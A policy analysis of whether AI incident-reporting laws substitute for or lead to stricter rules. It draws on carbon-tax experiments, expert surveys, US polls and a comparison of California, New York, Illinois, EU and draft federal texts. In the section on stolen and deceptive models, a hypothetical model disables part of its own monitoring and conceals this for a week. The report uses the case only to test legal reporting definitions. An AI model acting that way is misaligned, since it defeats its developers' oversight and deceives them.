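### Offering a mild policy beside a strict one

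In the experiments on substitution, researchers ask people which policies they would adopt and vary whether they are shown a milder option. The participants do not need to trust each other.

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six such experiments with about 4,400 participants. The strict policy in most of them was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild policy required large electricity suppliers to put households on a renewable plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers and could adopt both policies. In some experiments the comparison group could vote only on the tax, and in others it voted on the tax before it heard about the renewable policy.

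| People compared | Support for the tax without the green default | Support with it | Clear at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online workers | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 online workers | 72% | 63% | No |
| 399 online workers, with the costs of the tax spelled out | 46% | 38% | No |
| 402 online workers, with the costs spelled out | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 409 online workers, varying which policy came first | 61% | 43% | Yes |
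| 321 alumni of a public policy school, varying the order | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 379 online workers, varying the order | 70% | 60% | No |

Support fell every time, by 8 to 19 percentage points. It fell even among the alumni, who are the most interesting group for AI policy because more than half of those in the study had held a job that influenced public policy. The pattern was similar for pensions. Support for expanding social security was 59% when people voted on it first, but 41% when they voted first on automatic enrolment in a workplace savings plan.

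The green default reduced support for the carbon tax specifically because it was a cheaper answer to the same problem, not because participants were generally reluctant to adopt two policies at once. When the researchers replaced the green default with the savings plan, 44% of participants supported the tax whether or not the plan was also on offer. Voting on the tax first didn't reduce support for the green default either.

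Participants in most of the experiments also rated the default at least as effective as the tax, although the researchers expected it to do much less. The last experiment tried to correct this belief. In one version, the researchers explained that the default would have only a small effect on total emissions, and support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%. In another, they explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and support rose to 73%. Neither explanation noticeably reduced support for the default.

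Sponsors of an AI reporting law could try something similar. They could tell people that receiving a report does not give officials the power to stop a dangerous release, and give an estimate of what a licensing system would cost. Announcing the stricter measure at the same time might not be enough. In the experiment that varied the order, 45% of people supported the tax when they considered both policies together, only slightly more than the 43% who did when they voted on the default first.

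The analogy with reporting is limited because voters learn nothing new about climate change from a green default, but may learn a great deal about AI from incident reports. After a year of reports, demand for limits could rise if they were alarming or fall if they were dull. The participants answered all the questions in a few minutes and never saw a mild policy in operation, so the experiments measure only the immediate effect of being offered one.

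The experiments also measure what people say when their answers have no consequences. The online workers in the early experiments earned 50 cents for about five minutes. In a real campaign, supporters of a strict law and the companies opposing it would have months to argue over whether the mild one was enough.

### Voluntary action by companies

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) studied voluntary commitments, which are closer to the pledges AI companies have made. They tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when firms adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The activists' response is especially informative because one would expect them to keep asking for more.

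The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A voluntary AI safety commitment does more good if all the leading developers sign it, but full participation may also persuade legislators not to regulate the industry. The White House accord of September 2026, which has six signatories, could have this effect.

If a voluntary programme cuts pollution, a law has less left to achieve, and a sensible voter might want a weaker one. Losing interest in regulation is more worrying when a programme looks more effective than it is. Outsiders would find this difficult to detect in AI, because they often cannot check whether a company has followed its own safety framework.

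By contrast, another pair of studies from 2019 found that announcements of new corporate practices could increase public support for laws requiring those same practices, perhaps because the announcements drew attention to a problem. The effect depended on people's politics. The results may differ because these laws would only have made existing practices compulsory, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter rules. If so, voluntary incident reports could help a government pass a mandatory reporting law but still make it harder to pass a licensing law.

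### Trust among players and demand among observers

The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different people. The games measure whether the parties to an agreement trust each other enough to take the next step, while the surveys measure whether observers still think one is needed. If every developer reported its incidents promptly for a year, developers could come to trust each other more, and voters could come to believe the problem was under control.

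Which effect matters more depends on what is blocking the stricter rule. If the United States and China both wanted a limit on training but each feared the other would cheat, a series of small, visible commitments could help, and a fall in public concern might do little damage. The surveys are a better guide for a national licensing law, because a legislature can bind companies that don't trust each other but needs a reason to act against their wishes.

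Treaty negotiators need to trust the other side, and a government that has to win domestic approval needs voters or legislators who still care about the issue. A long series of easy steps might build that trust while reducing political demand for a treaty. No experiment has measured both effects together.

### Experiments on AI rules

The largest relevant experiment on AI is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because many proposals differed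 on several points at once, people's choices show how much each feature mattered.

People cared most about safety, choosing proposals that put it first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for government regulation over company self-regulation was about a quarter as large. It appeared in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in India or South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People overall preferred international rules to national ones, but in the two countries that matter most for a treaty on frontier AI, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

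These results bear only indirectly on substitution, because Lundgren and Tallberg presented self-regulation and government control as alternatives and did not test whether people who already had one would still ask for the other. When people rated each proposal separately, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint. This suggests that the public finds most forms of regulation acceptable and may not insist on the strictest.

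Some experts treat reporting as an alternative to limits. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds.

No known experiment tests whether AI reporting requirements affect later support for limits on AI. A simple version would tell a random half of the participants that a reporting law had just passed, then ask everyone whether they support AI licences. A better version would also have some participants read reports of serious near misses and others read reports of an uneventful year, then survey them again months later. It could include legislative staff as well as the public, since staff are closer to the decision. If support for licences fell only among those who had read about an uneventful year, the contents of the reports would matter more than the existence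 of the law.

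## What experts and the public say they support

The case for starting with reporting measures assumes that they attract wider agreement than harder ones. Researchers ran four relevant surveys of AI specialists in 2023 and 2024, and pollsters have since asked the American public broader questions. The specialists strongly supported incident reporting, but they supported audits just as much and pauses only somewhat less. Telling a government about a model before its release, also a reporting measure, was among the less popular ideas.

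### Whom the researchers asked

The earliest results appeared in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Jonas Schuett and six co-authors wrote 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do and asked specialists how much they agreed with each.

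*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) instead asked respondents whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) tested 98 statements about thresholds, the levels of capability, risk or computing power at which a company should have to act. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey for mapping disagreements among experts, to study the future of European AI rules.

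| Survey | Answers collected | Invited | Took part | From industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* | April–May 2023 | 92 | 51 (55%) | 25 people from AI companies |
| Ojanen and colleagues | From April to mid-2024 | 203 | 29 (14%) | Two people in one round, one in the other |
| Uuk and colleagues | August 2024 | 303 | 76 (25%) | 8% |
| Schuett and colleagues | September–October 2024 | 379 | 166 (44%) | 22% |

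All these answers date from before 2025, when models were far weaker and few AI laws were in force, so specialists may think differently now. The closest thing to an update is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carried on as usual. Five risks stayed above 10% even if everyone adopted pragmatic safeguards. Many of these experts would presumably want more than a modest set of measures, but they rated risks and responsibilities, not policies.

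### Reports, audits and pauses

The next table gives the closest equivalents from three of the surveys. Ojanen and colleagues asked mostly about the general direction of policy, so their results don't fit in it.

| Measure | Agreed that companies should do it: *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* | Thought it would reduce risk, lowest to highest of four risks: Uuk and colleagues | Average score from −2 to 2: Schuett and colleagues |
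|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 96% | 70–91% | – |
| Publishing risk findings | 86% | – | 0.81 (announcing that a model has crossed a threshold) |
| Notifying a government | 73% (before release) | – | 1.04 (when a model crosses a capability threshold) |
| Assessing risk before release | 98% | 70–86% | 1.46 (checking the thresholds before release) |
| Third-party audits | 98% | 62–87% | 1.28 (accredited outsiders check the thresholds) |
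| Pausing or halting | 92% | 51–78% | 0.83 (at a capability threshold, if safeguards are inadequate) |

Among the specialists surveyed in 2023, 49 of the 50 practices had majority support, and agreement averaged 85% across all practices. The exception was warning rival companies before releasing a powerful model, which 42% supported. With 51 respondents, support for audits and incident reports differed by one person, and support for audits and pauses by three, so the gaps are too small to rank these measures.

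*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* acknowledges that the abstract wording of its statements probably raised agreement. For example, the statement on pausing applied "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", without specifying who decides or how dangerous is sufficient. Respondents also answered quickly, taking a median of 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement.

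Uuk and colleagues found a wider spread of ratings. Incident reporting, which they combined with sharing information about security threats, had the highest ratings overall. It led audits by only about three people on each measure's best result and about six on the worst. Its lead of ten to fourteen people over red lines that would force a company to halt is harder to dismiss.

Uuk and colleagues also asked respondents to pick the ten measures that would together reduce risk most. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits, more than any other measure. Incident reporting stayed near the top, and more than 40% still picked the forced halts. The audits count as a harder measure because the researchers had told respondents to assume that the law required everything on the list. In an earlier pilot, 15 people attending an AI safety conference rated 37 measures. Their top five included the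 red lines but not incident reports.

The thresholds survey allows the cleanest comparison between reporting and pausing, because the same people rated both as responses to the same event. For a model that crosses a capability threshold, Schuett and colleagues found more support for telling an independent public body (1.16) than for pausing when the company has no adequate safeguards (0.83). Announcing the crossing publicly scored 0.81, slightly below pausing. For a model that crosses a red line, meaning a capability that no safeguard would make acceptable, telling the public body scored 1.35 and pausing scored 1.27, so the gap between them narrowed from 0.33 to 0.08.

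Support for strict rules also weakened as they became more specific. Respondents averaged zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically bar a model from release, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. The statement that capability thresholds should decide a pause in development was one of the most divisive of the 98. None of the surveys asked specialists directly about licences, which reporting is often supposed to lead to. The closest evidence comes from an open consultation alongside the thresholds survey, in which five of 45 participants proposed compulsory outside evaluation through licensing or certification.

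So the specialists preferred incident reports to forced halts, though not by much, and did not prefer them to audits.

### The reluctance to tell governments

In 2023, 73% of the 51 respondents supported notifying a government before release, well below the 92% who supported pausing. The gap in strong agreement was even wider. Only 13 respondents strongly agreed that companies should notify a government, compared with 38 for pausing and 39 for incident reports. Pre-deployment information sharing therefore fits awkwardly among the supposedly easy measures.

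Company staff were the least supportive. The following comparison from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* again uses scores from −2 to 2.

| Statement | AI company staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Pause if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 |
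| Publish the results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 1.22 | 0.25 |

Across all 50 statements, the staff agreed more strongly than the academics or the people from non-profits, but they were less supportive of involving a government or stopping. No single gap in the table is statistically significant, given how few people answered and how many statements the researchers compared. However, Schuett and colleagues found something similar a year later in a larger group. Private-sector respondents gave a score of 0.50 to telling an independent public body that a model had crossed a capability threshold, while the rest gave it 1.33. Among 98 statements, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance, but this one matches the earlier result.

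One explanation is that in spring 2023 hardly any government had an office able to receive such a notice. Schuett and his co-authors suspected that respondents to the similar statement on training runs did not know which authority it referred to. Another is legal risk. Participants at a workshop held during the survey pointed out that a plaintiff could use a company's risk disclosures as evidence against it. Governments have since set up testing institutes, which should have reduced the first problem, but reducing the legal risk would take something like a safe harbour.

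If the reluctance is real, it affects which steps should come first. Company staff seem comfortable with publishing documents and with review by their peers. But the argument for starting with reports because they provide information depends more on reports covering what companies would not publish, and on an official recipient who can act on it.

### How much the agreement is worth

In every survey the researchers chose whom to invite, and they tended to choose people they knew or had read. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* says that its list probably favoured experts its authors knew. At least three people who agreed to be named answered both that survey and the one by Uuk and colleagues. Uuk's respondents also included Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, who wrote the study of incident reporting systems discussed earlier. Repeated support for incident reporting therefore comes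 partly from a small community that has been developing the idea.

The respondents were also self-selected. Three-quarters of the people Uuk and colleagues invited did not complete the survey, including 29 who started but did not finish. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, so sceptics of regulation might well have ignored the invitation.

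A more basic difficulty is that respondents did not have to give anything up. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that each measure was well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. They warn that a high rating for effectiveness is not an endorsement, since a respondent could think a measure would work and still oppose it as too expensive. In the carbon tax experiments described earlier, support was far lower when researchers stated what the tax would cost.

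Because the surveys left out the drawbacks of each measure, they probably overstate support for the harder measures most. An incident report takes staff time and may embarrass the company, while a pause could make it lose its lead in the market. If respondents had weighed these drawbacks, or if more of them had come from industry, support for pauses would presumably have fallen further than support for reports. The near tie in these surveys may therefore understate how much easier it is to agree on reporting in practice.

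Ojanen and colleagues come closest to measuring the gap between what experts want and what they expect, because they asked European experts about both. About 48% thought it desirable for safety concerns to lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models, and 24% thought it undesirable, but only about one in ten thought it likely. Similarly, 86% thought robust global governance by the end of the decade was desirable, and 28% thought it was likely. Someone who wants strict limits but doubts that they will come can sensibly support reporting as the best available option, and would appear to be part of a consensus on reporting in a survey that measured only support.

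Some 80% of the same panel disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One respondent complained that developers had promised Britain early access for testing and then not provided it. When asked what would keep the EU's AI rules effective as technology changed, the experts put enforcement resources first, above the rules' technical design. At most three of the 29 respondents came from industry, so the answers are little guide to what companies would accept, but the panel's worry about enforcement applies to reporting laws as much as to other laws.

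### What Americans tell pollsters

Recent polls find that large majorities of Americans support measures that go beyond reporting. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A day later, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that a vast majority favoured requiring companies to meet such standards. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported on a Harvard poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

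Support for AI regulation is bipartisan. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Those wanting more included 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its results are consistent with those of other pollsters. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable.

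These headline polls asked about standards, tests and agencies, not incident reports or published disclosures, perhaps because few people have an opinion on who should receive a near-miss report. The polls cannot show whether the public prefers reporting to mandatory testing. They do suggest that mandatory testing is already popular, so a politician would not need to start with reporting to get voters used to regulation. The obstacles to testing rules seem to be companies, legislators or the lack of reliable tests.

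Opinion on limiting development is more mixed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an Associated Press poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another poll in which Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. A rule that delays a model's release until it passes a test would fit that preference better than a ban on training.

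Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites polling in which the public preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' assessments of themselves, and even to direct testing by the government. These preferences are compatible with the public's wish for a federal agency if the agency sets the requirement and outside experts do the inspecting.

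The specialists gave similar answers. Schuett and colleagues asked who should verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recorded scores of 1.28 for accredited third parties, 0.89 for state bodies and 0.79 for the companies themselves. Respondents firmly rejected letting companies set the thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments alone set them (−0.42). Checks by people independent of both companies and governments have perhaps the broadest support of any measure in these surveys and polls. Most accounts of the step-by-step strategy place such checks after reporting.

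There is less evidence from other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment compared government regulation with company self-regulation. It did not compare support for reporting requirements with support for tests or release limits. These samples include almost no legislators, whose votes would decide the matter. The European panel included five officials from the Commission and Parliament in each round.

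### Whether the public wants more than it has

The US public wants more AI oversight than the federal government has adopted. Three-quarters of voters favour a regulatory agency, but the June testing scheme and the September accord with six companies are both voluntary.

According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans wanting more AI regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. California's reporting law took effect and the companies signed the accord during that period, so the rise is slight evidence against the idea that weak measures take the place of strong ones by reducing demand for regulation. The evidence is only slight because most Americans have probably never heard of either measure, and alarming news about AI could have raised demand by more than the measures lowered it.

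Public demand for AI rules may not be strong enough to produce a law. Voters who agree in a poll that AI needs rules may not vote against a representative who fails to pass any. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. The Associated Press poll found little confidence in either party to manage AI.

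The most popular wording is also the easiest to satisfy with little effort. Quinnipiac published its finding of 86% support for independent safety standards the day after the companies signed an accord that includes independent audits. A voter who wanted such standards could read about the accord and reasonably think the standards now existed.

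## What laws and company commitments already have in common

Nearly all laws and company commitments on frontier AI call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess how dangerous their models are and reduce the risks they find. The American and European laws also require incident reports, but differ on which incidents developers must report. If thieves copied a developer's most capable model, the developer would probably have to tell the European Union but not California. Several legislatures tried to add stricter measures, such as audits, but dropped them before the final text. In 2026, Illinois kept one such measure, and members of Congress began drafting others.

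### The main texts

The oldest of these texts is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises that dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and has been signed by twenty leading AI companies. The EU enacted its AI Act a month later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine texts, explains that the Act's duties for frontier developers are broadly worded and that a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the Act.

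California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite much of it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor*, the last step of the rewriting came in March 2026. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Only California's law is in force so far. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

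The last row of the table is a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act.

| Text | Who is covered | What they must publish | What is reportable | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500m in revenue | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation |
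| New York, RAISE Act | Same, for models developed or operating in New York | Same | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
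| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Safety framework, possibly shortened | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, by type | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
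| Seoul commitments | The companies that signed | Safety framework | Nothing specified | None | Nobody | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50m in revenue | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents, with or without actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body | $1m per violation per day |

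The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps used to train a model. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models were above the American threshold and about fifteen were between the two. The real numbers are probably higher because companies often keep their computing figures secret, but the EU's rules clearly cover more models.

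The state laws require a small company with a very powerful model to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Even for them the state fines are modest. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. None of the three states promises a lower fine for prompt reporting, and a report might show that the developer had broken its own framework, which is a separate violation.

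South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. China does set deadlines, but they come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators have four hours. These rules would cover a model's misbehavior only if it disrupted a network or damaged data.

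### What the shared core requires

CSIS found four obligations in all nine of the texts it compared, which included bills that failed or are still pending and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. Developers must have a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess risks, and take steps to reduce them. Nearly all the texts also require security for model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Incident reporting is common in the legislation but is not among the four. Publishing a framework therefore has wider agreement in these texts than reporting incidents, although the specialists in the surveys slightly preferred incident reports.

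SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law lets each developer set the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

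A developer must comply with the framework it wrote, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. A company that commits to three named tests before each release could break the law by skipping one, while a company that commits to "appropriate testing" could hardly break it. New York's legislators may have seen this problem, because they required developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A developer in any of the three states can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

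The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but said that not all of them reported enough. For companies that were already careful, the law's framework requirement is what Downs and colleagues call shallow, because it requires little change in what they do. It requires more of the others, and it makes it harder for any company to quietly abandon its framework.

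The report on each new model must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security information if they describe the kind of material removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to show a model to the government before release, and the report on a new model can appear on release day. The nearest equivalent is a confidential summary, normally sent every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own models. This could alert officials to a model that the public has not seen, but it gives them the developer's conclusions without the means to check them. Pre-deployment information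 sharing in the United States still relies on voluntary arrangements, including agreements that, according to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The 2023 survey's finding that company staff were reluctant to notify governments is consistent with this gap.

According to CSIS, these laws are similar because the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on most of the texts between 2023 and 2025, and because state legislators coordinated with one another. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported an early California bill and then led part of the work on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write both the Code and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. New York and Illinois also copied long passages of SB 53 word for word, so the three state laws are more like one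 text adopted three times than three separate judgments. CSIS also notes that the Global South had no voice in the process. The overlap still helps developers, who can prepare much the same documents for each government, but it is weak evidence that governments with different interests would agree.

### A stolen model and a deceptive one

Suppose hackers break into a developer's servers and copy the weights of its newest model. They can then run it themselves and remove its safeguards. The developer discovers the theft four days later. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign yet that the hackers have used the model.

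Stealing a model's weights is not in itself a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. The law's definition covers unauthorized copying of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include property losses of more than $1 billion. The weights might be worth that much, but the loss has to involve the model itself helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. The model does none of these things when people steal it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition, so the developer would not have to report the theft in any of the three states, at least until someone was harmed.

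In Europe, the theft would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers have five days to report under the Code of Practice. They would probably also have to report it within 15 days under the draft Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm.

Suppose a model working inside an AI company disables part of the system that monitors it and conceals this for a week, but nothing leaves the company's servers and nothing breaks. The state laws' reporting trigger for deceptive models could cover this. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the federal draft leaves deception out of its definition. The European definition depends on serious harm or a security breach, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report the incident.

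The state laws could cover the deceptive model but miss the theft, and the federal draft would probably do the reverse. A legislator who wanted both incidents reported would need to combine the two definitions. SB 53's own definition also differs between chapters. In the whistleblower chapter, where it determines which employees are protected, it also includes a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property, but in the chapter on company reporting it does not.

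Because the state definitions exclude most near misses, a frontier developer could have repeated alarming failures for years without having to report any of them to California.

### When the clock starts and who reads the report

The difference between California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours is probably larger than it looks, because the two periods start at different points. California's begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's begins when the developer determines that one has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. In the case of the deceptive model, engineers might need a month to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer in California could argue that it had discovered nothing reportable until they finished, while in New York it might have to report by the end of the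 first week. The Illinois rule is like New York's. The bill and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) both give 72 hours, although CSIS lists Illinois with California's 15 days.

The report can be very short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. On their reporting forms, they also ask whether the incident involved internal use. They do not ask for logs, a cause or a plan to prevent a recurrence. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review each report but has no express power to demand more information. The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government.

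The public will see much less, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. Each state will instead publish an anonymized, aggregated summary every year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials may keep these summaries vague, because so few companies train frontier models that a detailed account could identify the developer even without its name.

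New York and Illinois also require these yearly reports to recommend any changes officials think the law needs. The statutes thus provide a way for information to lead to stronger rules, since someone has to read the reports and tell legislators what they imply. California's equivalent is narrower, because its Department of Technology will advise each year on the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, not on whether the developers' duties are adequate.

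### From California to Illinois

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned the California report on frontier AI. The legislature then turned that report's recommendations into SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Reporting was therefore a fallback after a stricter measure had failed, not a first step that everybody chose.

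In July 2025 the sponsors of SB 53 added a duty for developers to hire outside evaluators, but the final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used any. Reporting measures may be easier to accept than audits, but parts of the industry opposed them too. In Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), the Software & Information Industry Association called the bill "overly prescriptive" and objected to its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act.

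New York's legislators had included an audit requirement of their own. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Governor Kathy Hochul offered a version much closer to California's, including the 15-day deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline after a near stalemate. The final law also has higher fines for repeat violations and a dedicated office that developers pay for, but it lacks California's protection for whistleblowers, which CSIS considers an inexpensive and effective way to learn about risks early.

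Illinois copied most of this and restored the audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year who has no financial interest in it and whose pay does not depend on the result. In the version the state Senate passed, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or a model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires such an audit.

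New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the laws don't require a safety test. In the Illinois Senate's version, operating without a statement costs $1,000 a day. A future legislature could turn this registration into a licence by adding safety conditions, and it would already have a list of companies and an office to administer it.

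The rules became somewhat stricter in just over nine months, with a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and then audits. No state gained the power to stop a release, and the definition of an incident did not widen.

Illinois is the best evidence from legislation so far that stricter requirements can follow a reporting law, but it does little to support the argument that reported information helps lawmakers write stricter rules. California will not publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027, six months after Illinois acted. Illinois legislators could read companies' published frameworks, but they had no public record of California's incident reports to learn from. The idea of audits did not come from SB 53 either, since earlier bills in California and New York had already included them.

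A simpler explanation is that once California had enacted SB 53, other states had a text to copy, and their legislators could focus on a few additions. The opposition had also split. The NYU centre describes a fierce technology lobby in Illinois that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Those two companies may have found California's rules tolerable and so did not mind slightly stronger ones, which would support the step-by-step strategy. But they might have taken the same position without SB 53, since Anthropic had already published its own proposal for a transparency law in 2025. The George Washington University centre thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. If so, a single campaign may have won a little more in each state, which is not quite the same as a weak law making a strong one easier to pass.

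### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that contains most of SB 53 and adds audits that would go further than those in Illinois. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of the law's enactment and every six months afterwards. The auditor would judge both whether the company had followed the rules and whether its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could order an extra audit after a serious incident, and attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction.

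In July the part on frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The bill would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor.

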